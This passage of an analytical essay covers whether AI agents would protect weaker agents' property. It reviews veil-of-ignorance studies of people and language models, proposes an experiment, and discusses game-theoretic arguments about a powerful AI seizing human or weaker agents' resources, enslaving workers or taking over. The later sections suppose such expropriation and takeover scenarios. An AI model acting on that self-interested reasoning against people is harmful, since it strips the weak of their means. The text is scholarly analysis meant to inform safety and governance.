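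Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, found that uncertainty favoured the worst off instead. They ran five online studies with 2,508 participants, who played a tree-harvesting game for a cash bonus. Each player had one of four fields, some much denser with trees than others. An AI assistant could help with the harvest, and the participant chose one of two principles for it:

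- "Collect as many trees as possible", which meant helping players in the dense fields, where each minute of work yielded more.
- Collect trees for whoever was "most disadvantaged" when the round began, which meant helping players in the sparse fields.

Some participants chose before learning which field they had, and others chose afterwards. In the first study, the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged were 9.3 times as high among those who did not know their field as among those who did. In the next three studies, the odds were between 2.2 and 4.5 times as high.

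These results are compatible with those of Huang, Greene and Bazerman because they concern different choices. Suppose a lifeboat can save either five people or one, and you have the same chance of being any of the six. Your chance of survival is 5/6 if the boat goes to the five and 1/6 if it goes to the one. The worst outcome is death in both cases, so maximin favors neither choice, and anyone who wants to survive should send the boat to the five. Most people choose to save the five even without imagining that they could be any of the six. In *The Intensive Care Lifeboat*, a survey about rationing in neonatal intensive care, an overwhelming majority of lay respondents chose to save the larger number.

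In the harvesting game, by contrast, the worst position is better under one principle than under the other, so a cautious player can insure against a sparse field by giving up some of the expected harvest. Choosing an ownership rule involves a similar trade-off when taking adds to total wealth, as in case 2. When taking is wasteful, as in case 1, there is no such trade-off, because the blind rule produces the most total wealth and also makes the worst outcome as good as possible.

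The studies also differ in the kind of uncertainty participants faced. Huang, Greene and Bazerman's participants imagined not knowing who they were, as in Rawls's thought experiment. Weidinger and colleagues' participants knew who they were but had not yet learned their field. This is closer to Buchanan's veil of uncertainty, although the researchers call it a veil of ignorance.

Some of the imaginary exercise's effect may also come from considering more than one side. *Moral Decision Making* (Martin, Kusev and colleagues, 2021) reviews work in which people who saw a dilemma from both the passenger's and the pedestrian's side made utilitarian choices.

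### Insurance or fairness

Buchanan and Tullock's theory predicts that people behind the veil protect the worst off to protect themselves. Weidinger and colleagues looked for this motive by measuring participants' attitudes to risk and asking them to explain their choices. In the initial study, attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5 percent of the variation in choices behind the veil, while whether a participant's explanation mentioned fairness or equality accounted for 51.2 percent.

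The comparison probably exaggerates the role of fairness, because people explained their choices afterwards and may have been justifying them. A short questionnaire may also measure attitudes to risk poorly. But if fairness explains most of the effect, the experiment supports Rawls's account of the veil more than Buchanan and Tullock's, and an AI agent without a sense of fairness might not behave as these people did.

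In one follow-up study, Weidinger and colleagues told participants that the other players were computer bots. Participants who did not know their field were still more likely to help the disadvantaged, even though they had no other people to be fair to. This result gives some support to the insurance explanation.

In the other study, the researchers replaced the descriptions of the principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B". Participants could still see charts of how each principle would distribute the harvest, which they should have been able to use to calculate their own risk. But not knowing their field no longer had a reliable effect on their choice. The word "disadvantaged", or some other part of the description, seems to have prompted much of the concern for the worst off.

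Weidinger and colleagues also tested whether people would stick to their choice after moving to a field where the other principle would pay them more. In their second study, 66 percent of those who had chosen to help the disadvantaged from behind the veil repeated that choice, compared with 30 percent of those who had made it knowing their field. Among people who had chosen the largest harvest, the rates were similar for the two groups, at 29 and 33 percent. The second choice was hypothetical, so nobody lost money by repeating the first.

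### AI groups in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiment

Deck and colleagues repeated Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiment with groups of five AI agents. Their main comparison used three of Google's Gemini 2.5 models. They also ran groups with three Chinese models (from the DeepSeek, ChatGLM and Qwen families) and three other US models (gpt-oss-120b and two versions of Grok). In a further test with the Gemini models, they varied the language of the prompts and of the agents' personas.

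| Groups | Highest floor | Highest average | Average with a floor | Average with a limited gap | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 human groups | 1 | 1 | 23 | 2 | 7 |
| 33 Gemini groups | 0 | 1 | 29 | 0 | 3 |
| 33 groups of Chinese models | 14 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 4 |
| 33 groups of other US models | 4 | 2 | 21 | 0 | 6 |
| 34 groups, English | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 4 |
| 34 groups, Mandarin | 1 | 0 | 27 | 0 | 6 |
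| 34 groups, Spanish | 0 | 0 | 17 | 2 | 15 |

The Gemini groups chose the average with a floor more often than the students did (88 percent versus 68 percent). With so few groups, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 8 percent of the time.

Fourteen of the 33 groups of Chinese models chose the highest floor, compared with four of the 33 groups of other US models. This difference is harder to attribute to chance, which would produce a gap that large only about 1 percent of the time. A single unusual model could account for much of the gap, because the counts pool three models from each country. But uncertainty about income class cannot explain it, because all 66 groups were equally uncertain.

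Self-interest also cannot explain the effect of language. In English, 30 of 34 groups chose the average with a floor. In Spanish, only 17 did, and 15 failed to agree. Translating the instructions does not change the payoffs or the odds, so agents calculating their own interest should have voted the same way in both languages. This counts against the premise that each agent chooses the rule that best serves its own aims, at least for these models in this setting.

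The agents' aims were unclear. The students took home money, but each agent saw only a number in its prompt representing its bank balance. Deck and colleagues also told the agents to behave like college students, so the agents may have matched the human results partly by imitating students. The researchers left out the comprehension test because they thought careful prompts made it unnecessary, so we cannot tell how many agents misunderstood the principles.

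Neither version of the experiment included groups that knew their income class before choosing, so we don't know whether uncertainty changed anyone's vote. Gemini agents might have recommended an average with a floor even if they had known they would be rich.

### Models that already know their share

*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) studied what models do when they know what they have. Each model played one of four pirates dividing ten items of treasure. It learned how much each item was worth to it and which items it would receive. It then said either whether its share was acceptable or whether it wanted to swap with another pirate, depending on the version of the task. The researchers compared the answers with those of 150 people who faced the same situations.

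The models were less likely than people to rate their share as acceptable. People did so 73 percent of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra 30 percent of the time. When a swap could leave both pirates at least as well off, every model accepted it in more than 80 percent of cases, while people accepted fewer than half. Most models never made a swap that helped another pirate at their own expense, but a substantial fraction of people did.

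This pattern is close to what Buchanan and Tullock assume about choosers. These models did not sacrifice themselves for others, but they readily cooperated when they lost nothing by it. An agent of this kind might prefer trading with the weak to taking from them if it gained as much from trade, but it would have little reason to protect them once it knew it was strong.

Han and colleagues examined the written reasoning of three models and found that it also depended on how the question was asked. When asked whether a share was acceptable, the models often compared it with an equal share or with what the others had received. When asked whether they wanted to swap, they mostly considered only their own payoff, unless they already had the bundle they liked best. An agent might therefore judge a threshold rule unacceptable and still vote for it when asked which rule it wants.

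*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) found similar effects in older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All four models it tested changed how they divided goods when they were among the recipients, while people's answers did not change significantly. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently preferred equal outcomes when choosing from a list of options, but rarely proposed them when devising their own allocation. Asking models to choose from three ownership rules could therefore make them look more egalitarian than they would be if they wrote the rule.

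### Agents that write rules while the weakest is removed

In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) had agents act under their constitutions. In one simulation, six copies of gpt-oss-120b traded resources for 40 rounds. Each started with its own stock and a private goal, such as collecting a certain amount of timber and spice. Every ten rounds, a program called the overseer removed the trader that had completed the smallest part of its goal, so two of the six were left at the end.

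Some groups had no constitution. Others started with a blank one and voted on amendments every ten rounds. The rest received one that an automated search had designed in advance by trying many versions and keeping those that scored well on productivity, survival and lack of conflict.

The designed constitution's five rules required traders to offer only goods they had, accept trades that met their needs, announce what they were looking for, reject offers only when they could not fulfil them, and trade away any surplus. These rules may have helped the weakest trader find partners, but none gave it a minimum income or a reprieve from the overseer. On average, traders completed 72 percent of their goals under this constitution and 71 percent with no constitution.

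The agents that wrote their own rules showed more concern for the weakest, at least in the rules they wrote. In five of the ten runs they adopted some form of redistribution, but the simulation did not carry it out, so the rule worked only if the other traders chose to follow it. Average goal completion was 66 percent in the five runs with redistribution and 65 percent in the other five. The overseer removed four traders in every run, regardless of the rules.

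All ten of these groups also set minimum standards for contributions or performance, which put extra pressure on whoever was struggling. In the run with the best overall score, the agents required every trader to complete at least 70 percent of its goals and penalised those that repeatedly fell short. They also declared that a trader averaging 80 percent or more should be exempt from removal even if it ranked last, which amounts to a threshold rule.

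We can learn little about the veil from these votes, because each agent could see its own record when it proposed amendments. The overseer also required that four traders be removed, so saving one meant removing another. By contrast, a capability-blind ownership rule can protect all ten agents in the earlier example.

Another simulation by Niranjani and colleagues comes closer to the problem of ownership. Agents gathered resources on a grid and could attack or steal from one another. The designed constitution forbade them to attack or steal unless another agent had attacked them in the same turn, which protects every agent's holdings regardless of the agent's strength. No attacks or thefts occurred in the ten runs under that constitution, compared with an average of 1.6 per run under the agents' own rules and 2.7 with no constitution.

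The agents never adopted a comparable deterrent. In their highest-scoring run on the grid, they guaranteed everyone at least 5 percent of communal resources, which resembles a floor rule, but they did not ban theft. An outside search that was penalized for conflict produced the rule closest to a capability-blind right. This is evidence that such a rule can work well for a group, but not that agents who do not know their position would choose it.

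### Why the models' votes are hard to interpret

A model can recommend protecting the worst off without considering its own position. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, describes four ways in which a language model might come to sound impartial:

- It might reason from behind the veil, as Rawls intended.
- It might average the many positions in its training text.
- It might repeat the views of the educated, mostly English-language institutions that produce much of that text.
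- It might give fair-sounding answers because its developers rewarded them.

Rawls's argument is famous and Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiment is widely cited, so both were probably in the models' training data. Deck and colleagues found that language affects the vote, which fits the last three explanations better than it fits reasoning from behind the veil of ignorance.

The income classes in the experiments also differ from capability in three ways. Students could do nothing to avoid drawing the poorest class, whereas an agent may be able to estimate its future capability from its past performance. Drawing the richest class gave a student no power over the others, but a more capable agent may be able to take what others own. The odds of each income class were also fixed, while nobody can state the exact odds that a future upgrade will succeed.

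### How to test uncertainty about capability directly

No experiment found so far varies AI agents' uncertainty about their future capability and records which ownership rule they choose. The harvesting game comes closest because its positions differ in productivity, but its participants were people, and they chose who would receive help rather than who could keep what they had.

An experimenter could turn the ten-agent example into a direct test. All ten agents would run on the same model, so that differences between models could not be mistaken for effects of rank. Each would have a task, such as solving a set of programming problems, and would earn credits to buy the computing time it needs. The agents would vote on an ownership rule, and then an upgrade would give some of them better tools and larger working budgets. If the rule allowed seizure, agents would then compete for one another's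 credits, and the more capable ones would usually win.

The agents would have to care about credits, and they may not care about a number in a prompt. Making task success depend on credits would help. The experimenter should also check beforehand that agents will work harder to earn credits when they aren't choosing a rule. If they won't, their votes are weak evidence about self-interest.

The experimenter would vary each agent's chance of landing in the bottom two. In one version, every agent has a 0.2 chance. In another, nine agents have a 0.14 chance and the tenth has a 0.74 chance. In a third, all ten know their rank, so eight have a chance of 0 and two have a chance of 1. The table shows which of the three original rules a self-interested agent would choose when the floor is 4 credits.

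| Chance of landing in the bottom two | Case 1, risk-neutral | Case 1, square-root | Case 2, risk-neutral | Case 2, square-root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| 0.14 | Threshold | Blind | Threshold | Floor |
| 0.2 | Blind | Blind | Threshold | Floor |
| 0.74 or 1 | Blind | Blind | Blind | Blind |

An agent repeating a lesson about fairness from its training would give the same answer in every row, while a self-interested agent would change its answer as the odds changed. The point where it switched would indicate how much it dislikes risk.

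In some runs, the experimenter should replace the stated odds with a record of past upgrades and ask each agent to estimate its own chance. This would be more realistic and would reveal overconfidence, which could lead agents to vote for a threshold rule they would otherwise reject.

Agents would choose among the three rules and, in separate runs, set the floor anywhere from 0 to 10 credits. Unless they like risk, agents with equal odds of each position should set the floor at 10 in case 1 and usually lower in case 2. Some agents should write their own rule instead, since models can behave differently when they aren't given options.

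The wording also needs to vary. Some agents would read ordinary descriptions of the rules, while others would see only neutral labels and the payoffs. If support for the blind rule disappeared among agents who saw only the labels, the descriptions would explain much of that support. The effect of the veil disappeared in this way for Weidinger and colleagues' participants. Neuman suggests inventing group names, such as Orins and Belans, so that models cannot rely on what they learned about real groups. He also recommends comparing models before and after the training that shapes their answers, which would help to show where any preference for fairness came from.

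Running both cases would show whether agents notice whether seizure wastes credits or adds to them. The experimenter could also raise the value of a credit, because many models become more cautious as stakes rise. In the most severe version, an agent with no credits would have to abandon its task, so even a risk-neutral agent might reject the threshold rule in case 2.

Half of the groups would learn their ranks before voting and half afterwards, with everything else the same. Each agent would vote privately, and one randomly selected vote would decide the rule, so no agent could gain by misreporting its preference. In case 1, if the agents are self-interested and know their ranks, eight of the ten should vote for the threshold rule and two for the blind rule. If they don't know their ranks and are equally likely to hold each one, all ten should vote for the blind rule. If all ten voted for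 the blind rule in both conditions, something other than uncertainty would explain why they protected the weakest.

The test would need more groups than Deck and colleagues used. It would need about 66 per condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between their Gemini groups and the students. The ten votes within a group should not count as ten independent results, because copies of one model are likely to reason alike.

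People could take part in a similar test, with practice or training instead of upgrades, but the experimenter would have to check that their performance matched the planned ranks. In the version of the harvesting game where participants controlled a character, Weidinger and colleagues had to drop 421 of 707 people from one analysis because their harvests did not match the expected ranking. Some players with good fields did worse than players with poor ones. AI agents could also depart from the planned ranking, for example if an agent with a smaller budget used it better.

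## What happens when the strong know they will stay strong

An agent that is certain to be among the eight strongest of the ten gains from the threshold rule. Buchanan and Tullock recognized this kind of problem in 1962 and limited their theory to account for it. The chapter that sets out their theory, available on Econlib, lists six conditions for supporting a partisan rule. They thought people would hardly ever meet all six, but AI agents choosing an ownership rule could meet them more easily.

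### Six conditions for supporting a partisan rule

In case 1, where seizure wastes credits, agents with equal odds of holding each rank choose the blind rule. A strong agent that wants the threshold rule instead has to meet these conditions:

1. *It can predict which issues will arise.* This is easy, because an ownership rule mostly settles one recurring issue, whether a stronger agent may take a weaker one's credits.
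2. *It can predict how the general rule would settle some of them.* The blind rule always gives the same answer, which is that nobody may take anything.
3. *It expects some of those outcomes to be worse for it than under another rule.* The blind rule costs a strong agent the 1.875 credits per period that it would gain by taking.
4. *A rule exists that would give it better outcomes on those issues.* The threshold rule would.
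5. *Its gains on those issues exceed its losses on everything else.* The agent has to know that it will stay strong and that the threshold rule won't hurt it in some other way.
6. *Everyone can agree on the partisan rule.* The agents that expect to end up at the bottom have every reason to refuse.

The case against partisan rules therefore depends on the last two conditions. Buchanan and Tullock thought the fifth required near-omniscience because they had in mind voting rules that govern a long series of decisions. A citizen who wins the vote on roads may lose the vote on schools, so even a dictator free to write the whole constitution might choose rules that work well for everyone. Capability, however, is likely to help an agent in one dispute after another. Forecasting its own rank takes much less than omniscience, and it would let an agent forecast most of the outcomes that matter to it.

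The sixth condition gives the weak more protection. Suppose everyone knows their rank, and the strong try to buy the consent of the two weakest agents, which each want at least the 10 credits they would have under the blind rule. In case 1, the threshold rule leaves the group with 95 credits. After paying the weak 20, the strong would have 9.375 each, less than under the blind rule. In case 2, the group has 110 credits, so the strong could pay the weak and still have 11.25 each, but the weak would then be no worse off than under the blind rule.

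So if the strong need everyone's consent, as Buchanan and Tullock assume, knowing their rank does not let them gain by making the weak worse off. The result also depends on what happens if they fail to agree. If the alternative is a free-for-all, the weak may settle for much less than 10.

### When one group expects to stay dominant

Buchanan and Tullock's "third, and most important" qualification concerns groups in which one side expects to stay on top. They require the people choosing a constitution to approach it as equals, in the sense that they accept any differences in wealth or talent without rancor and those differences don't provide a predictable basis for permanent coalitions.

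Buchanan and Tullock argued that without that kind of equality, members of a dominant group "would never rationally choose", on purely economic grounds, to give less fortunate people an equal part in government. The group might do so for other reasons, but Buchanan and Tullock doubted that the less fortunate would believe it was for their benefit. They concluded that their theory has little relevance to a society sharply divided by class, race, religion or ethnicity if one of the resulting coalitions has a clear advantage when the society chooses its rules.

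They then warned against making too much of this, arguing that some mobility between groups can give even a very diverse society the necessary equality. In their view, the theory fails completely only in groups that cannot have a democratic constitution and do not really form a society. This reply defends the theory partly by narrowing what counts as a society. Ten agents whose ranks never change may not qualify, but they still have to live under some ownership rule.

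The reply also leaves open how much mobility is enough. Suppose that, of ten agents, eight each have a 5 percent chance of landing in the bottom two and the other two each have an 80 percent chance. The table shows what one of the eight expects under each rule.

| Case and type of agent | Blind rule | Floor rule | Threshold rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, risk-neutral (expected income) | 10 | 10.77 | 11.28 |
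| Case 2, risk-neutral (expected income) | 10 | 11.84 | 13.06 |
| Case 1, square-root (expected utility) | 3.162 | 3.269 | 3.274 |
| Case 2, square-root (expected utility) | 3.162 | 3.425 | 3.523 |

The threshold rule comes first in every row. A more cautious agent with logarithmic utility, for which an income of zero is infinitely bad, would reject it, but would also choose the floor of 4 credits over full protection in both cases. A risk-neutral agent in case 1 would need a chance above 15.8 percent to prefer the blind rule to the threshold rule, and a complete reshuffle of the ranks gives it only 20 percent. For agents like these, the upgrades would therefore have to reshuffle the ranks almost at random.

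### Large gaps and predictable gaps

Even when the gap in capability is large, agents don't know which rule will favor them unless they can predict who will be ahead. Suppose the strongest agent is a thousand times as capable as the weakest, but every upgrade reshuffles the ranks at random. Each agent still has a 0.2 chance of landing in the bottom two. If the strongest is instead only 1 percent ahead, but that is enough to win every contest and the order never changes, every agent knows which rule favors it.

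The size of the gap can still affect the choice by changing how much the strong gain from taking. If the strong could make each credit they take worth 3 instead of 1.5, each strong agent would have 17.5 credits under the threshold rule. The break-even probability would rise to 0.43 for a risk-neutral agent and 0.24 for a square-root agent. Both would then prefer the threshold rule to the blind rule even if they were equally likely to hold each rank.

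### Contracts between unequals

Buchanan later dropped the assumption of uncertainty. In *Constitutional Contract*, the fourth chapter of *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), he asked what law would emerge among people who were unequal and did not expect that to change.

He began with two people on an island without law. Each can put effort into producing goods, guarding them or stealing from the other. Eventually they reach a point where neither can do better by changing only their own behavior. Each then knows roughly what to expect without a deal, so they can start to bargain. Guarding and stealing take effort away from production, so both can gain by agreeing to disarm.

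For example, suppose a strong agent and a weak one each earn 10 credits. Without rules, the strong agent spends 2 credits on attack, the weak one spends 1 on defense, and the strong one takes 6, which leaves the strong agent with 14 and the weak one with 3. A capability-blind right would leave each with 10, so the strong agent would refuse it. But fighting wastes 3 credits. If the weak agent instead handed over 5 in return for peace, they would have 15 and 5, and both would be better off. Any payment above 4 and below 7 credits would benefit both. The weak agent therefore gets a guaranteed minimum, which depends on how much it could have kept in a fight.

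Being good at fighting is also different from being good at producing. In one of Buchanan's examples, the more productive person has to give goods to the less productive one, who would otherwise do better by stealing. An agent that ranks last at earning credits might likewise get protection, and even a subsidy, if it is good enough at stealing.

At the other extreme, one party may be strong enough to kill the other but prefer to let it work and then seize nearly everything. Buchanan says the disarmament deal may then resemble a slave contract, in which the weak produce for the strong and keep a little more than bare subsistence. Both sides are better off than with no contract because they save the effort of fighting. He admits that this is a "somewhat tortuous interpretation" of slavery, but he wants a theory that covers every case.

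### The slaveowner's veto and the right to leave

Buchanan was trying to explain slavery, and he later wrote that it plainly violates basic fairness. Meadowcroft (2023), in *Exchanges with and without the sword*, argues that Buchanan's theory nevertheless leads to an illiberal result. Buchanan wanted reforms to have the consent of everyone whose rights they would change. Under this rule, a slave owner could veto abolition, because the slave contract gives the owner a right to the slave.

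One way around a veto is to pay for consent, as Britain did when it compensated slaveowners before abolishing slavery in its territories in 1833. Meadowcroft thinks paying might be the least bad option if it prevents a war, but an owner who refuses to sell could keep people enslaved for generations.

The ten agents would face a similar problem if they wanted to repeal a threshold rule once the ranks were fixed. In case 1, the strong gain 15 credits per period from the rule, and repeal would return 20 to the weak. The weak could pay the strong 15 to repeal the rule and keep 2.5 each. In case 2, the strong gain 30, which is more than the weak could pay.

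Critics have also questioned whether a slave contract is an agreement at all. The political theorist Carole Pateman objected that a social contract between unequals creates a society of masters and slaves. Meadowcroft accepts that it can, but points out that Buchanan was trying to show how unequal starting points lead to unequal contracts. David Gauthier, who had his own contract theory, observed that slaves would walk away if their masters removed the chains and dismissed the guards.

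Buchanan answered that we can call an arrangement coercive only by comparing it with a feasible alternative, and that the slave could not have lived independently with the master nearby. But the master himself had removed that alternative. By this reasoning, a contract becomes less coercive as the strong agent cuts off more of the weak agent's options.

Meadowcroft's remedy is a right of exit, which he takes from the political philosophers Chandran Kukathas and Robert Nozick. Kukathas imagined a liberal society as an archipelago of communities that hold different values, some of them illiberal, and that anyone may leave. We would tell a real agreement from one that rests on force by asking whether people would stay if they could leave. Buchanan resisted any right that existed before people agreed to it. Meadowcroft replies that Buchanan's account of human nature supports a right of exit,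 because in that account people can imagine a different life and remake themselves.

Being able to leave can greatly improve the terms for the weak. If the weak agent in the earlier example could move somewhere safe and keep 7 credits, it would pay at most 3 for peace instead of up to 7. The strong agent would also have to accept less, because it cannot rob an agent that has left.

But a right of exit protects a weak agent only if the agent has somewhere to go, and Meadowcroft leaves open whether other communities must admit people who leave. An AI agent that can run only on a stronger agent's machines has nowhere to go. A right of exit also limits the strong, so agents that are sure they will stay strong need some other reason to grant it.

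### Protecting the weak in order to trade with them

Trade could provide such a reason. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, use game theory to argue that people should let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for harm. They begin with humans and AIs that have conflicting goals and no enforceable agreements. If neither side attacks, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack.

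Enforceable contracts also let the two sides make small trades worth 3 to each. A single trade is worth far less than a successful attack, but the sides can keep trading, and after 1,667 trades each has gained more than 5,000. A side that expects an attack should still attack, so Salib and Goldstein see legal rights partly as a signal that people intend to cooperate.

They leave out discounting and suggest that it would generally just increase the number of trades needed, but that is true only for a patient agent. If an agent values each trade at a fraction δ of the one before, an endless series of trades is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. With one trade a day, the agent would have to value a trade a year from now at more than about 80 percent of a trade today. With one trade an hour, almost any agent would be patient enough.

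There is evidence that trade helps keep the peace among people. Salib and Goldstein cite Saumitra Jha's finding that Hindus and Muslims have less conflict today in Indian cities where the two groups traded in the past. But those groups had something to offer each other, and the weak may not have anything the strong want to buy.

Salib and Goldstein's answer is comparative advantage. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her taxes in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in billings, so she pays an accountant $300 to do them. Similarly, an AI that is better than people at everything might still hire them to maintain its servers so it can use its computing power for something more valuable.

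This works only if the weaker party does not use up whatever the stronger one is short of. An AI that is short of chips could gain by hiring people, because people can live without AI chips. If it is short of energy, which people also need, it would do better to seize the power supply and let them starve.

Weaker AI agents are more vulnerable than people because they need chips to run, as strong agents do. If a strong agent can produce 15 credits' worth of work in the machine time a weak one needs to produce 10, it would rather use that time itself. The weak agent is worth hiring only for jobs it can do with very little machine time, and even then the strong agent might be able to run a copy of it instead.

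The benefits of trade also justify only some equal rights. Salib and Goldstein would give AIs the rights they need to do business, but they think that giving AIs rights to improve themselves, reproduce or keep secrets would make people less safe.

### Sparing the weak because fighting is costly

The strong might also leave the weak alone to avoid the losses from a fight. Salib and Goldstein imagine a war that would destroy 20 percent of all resources and that either side is equally likely to win. Each side can expect 40 percent from fighting, so both prefer a settlement that gives them more.

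If one side has a 95 percent chance of winning, it expects to get 76 percent of all resources from fighting, and the other side expects 4 percent. A settlement would still save 20 percent, but it could leave the weaker side with barely more than 4 percent. The cost of fighting gives both sides a reason to settle, but it doesn't give the stronger side a reason to accept equal terms.

In case 1, the strong still gain from attacking because the lost credits come out of what they take from the weak. Strong agents that know their rank would hold back only if each also lost more than 1.875 of its own credits by attacking.

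The weak can sometimes make it less worthwhile for the strong to seize their resources. Retreating armies have burned their own crops, and Salib and Goldstein suggest that people could build a system to destroy resources an AI wants if it took over. Similarly, a weak agent might arrange for its credits to be deleted automatically if another agent seized them. The strong would then gain nothing by seizing them, unless they could disable the system first. Salib and Goldstein accept that an arbitrarily powerful AI could win with almost no losses and would have no need to trade.

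### A ruler's stake in its subjects' work

A ruler that can take whatever it likes may still want its subjects to remain productive. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, imagines an AI that is far more capable than people, gives no weight to their welfare, and wants the zinc they own. If people can credibly punish theft, the AI buys the zinc. Thompson then removes people's protections one by one.

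In the first case, people cannot punish the AI but can move to a rival's territory. Thompson draws on the economist Charles Tiebout's work on competition between local governments. If the AI takes everything, people leave and it loses what they would have produced, so a patient AI takes less. This protects people even if nobody recognizes a right to leave, but it fails if the rivals collude or one AI dominates the rest.

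An AI without rivals has what the economist Mancur Olson called an encompassing interest in its subjects' output. Let S be what it gets by taking everything now, s what it gets in each later period from people who have little reason to work, and T what it gets per period from a moderate tax. With δ now applied to each period, it chooses the tax when

δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s).

Suppose a weak agent earns 10 credits per period. A ruler could take all 10 now and then only 2 per period, or it could tax the agent 6 every period. The formula gives 4/8, so a ruler with δ above 0.5 chooses the tax. The weak agent then keeps 4 credits per period, the same as under the floor rule in the ten-agent example. A patient ruler would set the tax at the level that raised the most over time, so it would provide full protection only if every tax lost the ruler more through reduced output than it raised.

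Thompson's ruler never buys what it can tax. Salib and Goldstein's AI prefers trade partly because it has no way to tax in their game, where attacks are all or nothing and courts enforce the small contracts. A strong agent that can safely take a little at a time has less reason to respect the property of the weak, even if it wants them to keep working.

Thompson also considers an AI that can deal with people only once. People make only enough zinc for themselves unless the AI pays them in advance, and it cannot steal zinc they have not yet produced. If it values the future enough, it pays. But in this game, the AI can only trade with people, steal from them or ignore them. An AI that could punish people for refusing to work would not have to pay them, and the result would be closer to Buchanan's slave contract. Thompson argues that even an enslaving AI would look after its workers to the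 extent that this increased their output.

By his account, the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the AI, they have nowhere else to go, and the AI is impatient. He expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. But an agent that expects its developer to replace it next month might be impatient. Thompson's argument also depends on the weak producing something the strong want, and he too bases this on comparative advantage.

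### Agents that produce nothing

Suppose a weak agent owns 10 credits but can no longer earn any. A strong agent could take all 10 now and would get nothing afterwards, so S is 10 and s is 0. T is also 0 because there is no future output to tax. Thompson's condition becomes δ ≥ 1, which the strong agent can't meet if it discounts the future even slightly, so it takes everything.

Trade might protect the weak agent for a while. Salib and Goldstein note that an AI could gain by buying resources it values more than their owners do, but only until it has bought them. After that, owners whose labor has no value have nothing left to offer. Being able to leave also gives the weak agent little protection, because no rival gains by attracting an agent that produces nothing.

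A strong agent that needs nothing from the weak might ignore them. Thompson points out that it could still harm them as a side effect of its projects, for example through pollution. He suggests the weak might pay it to stop, but a weak agent with no income would soon run out of money.

The weak agent may still be able to do damage. If it could destroy 3 credits' worth of the strong agent's property before losing a fight, the strong agent would give up as much as 3 credits to avoid the fight. If the weak agent can neither produce nor do damage, a self-interested strong agent has no reason to protect it unless the strong agent could one day be in the same position.

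## Whether AI agents should expect to be overtaken

In *The case for AI property rights*, last edited in January 2026, Guive Assadi argues that almost every strong AI agent will one day be overtaken. Assadi proposes that AIs should be able to earn wages and own property. AIs with property would then leave people's property alone even after human labor had lost all its value, Assadi argues, because each generation of AIs would expect a better one to make it obsolete too. Unlike Salib and Goldstein's argument, this one doesn't require people to have something to sell, so it could protect even a weak agent that owns 10 credits and can never earn another.

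### Why the other 49 states don't take Alaska

Property in Alaska, excluding federal land, is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war if Alaskans fought back. Assadi thinks their restraint comes partly from goodwill but more from fear. If 49 states took everything from one, people in each of the 49 would wonder whether they were next. They would also find less to buy, because people work and invest less when they may lose the proceeds.

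Assadi's evidence for this second cost is War Communism, the policy under which the Bolsheviks seized Russia's industry and requisitioned crops between 1918 and 1921. In a 2026 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, Assadi said that industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so expropriation does not explain the whole collapse.

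The Bolsheviks were also taking from people who ran factories and grew food. Filan objected that if AIs do all the useful work, nobody needs to keep humans motivated, so taking their property might not reduce output. He added that he can easily imagine himself in an Alaskan's place, while a highly productive AI has little in common with an idle human.

Assadi replied with an example. Suppose there are three kinds of AI, with A the least capable, B in the middle and C the most capable. All of them work, while humans live off their own investments. If the AIs seize the humans' property, the A AIs will see that they could be next. Filan asked why they would worry, since the others could spare everyone who was still useful. Assadi answered that the A AIs will probably stop being useful one day too, and will still own whatever they have saved. They will then be in the same position as the humans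 were, so a norm that protects only those who work is bad for any AI that expects to stop working.

Filan described a threshold rule that protects agents above some level of usefulness. The A AIs are above that level today, but they have reason to oppose the rule if they expect to fall below the threshold. The B AIs have the same reason if they expect a D generation.

Assadi would give these rights only to AIs whose goals persist from one situation to the next, and thought that Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the time of the interview, did not yet qualify.

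### Hanson's earlier argument

The economist Robin Hanson made a similar case in *Prefer Law To Values*, a 2009 post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He asked readers to imagine choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they care mostly about whether the people there will respect their property. Hanson thought humans would be in this position once robots became vastly more capable. If the robots kept the peace with humans through the same law they used among themselves, humans could live comfortably on their savings.

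Many of his readers asked why the robots wouldn't exterminate everyone. Hanson answered the next day in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*. He argued that people today could agree to kill all retirees and divide up their property, but this would be hard to organize, and the first success would make the next easier. Everyone would then have more reason to fear belonging to a later target group. He quoted his 1994 essay about uploads (digital copies of human minds), which said that short people don't kill all the tall people tonight because blond people might be the victims next week.

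Hanson's version depends on uncertainty. Everyone belongs to many small groups, and nobody knows which of them a future majority will choose. Assadi's version would work even if an AI knew exactly when it would become obsolete.

Neither version requires every agent to be afraid. In *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, Katja Grace examines Hanson's claim for a world in which no agent is stronger than all the others combined. Anyone who wants to rob a minority there needs a majority, measured by power, to join in or stand aside. Some agents may be sure they will always be on the winning side, but if enough others are unsure, that majority will be hard to assemble.

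Secure property also doesn't guarantee that people could buy much with it. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson lists being outbid by the rich as a fear that remains even if the peace holds.

### How soon an agent must expect to decline

We can make Assadi's argument exact with case 1 of the ten-agent example, in which taking wastes a quarter of the credits. Suppose an agent will be among the eight strongest for n periods and then in the bottom two for good. While it is strong, taking from the weak adds 1.875 credits to its income each period. Once it is weak, it has an income of 10 credits per period from work or savings, and will lose all of it if stronger agents take from it.

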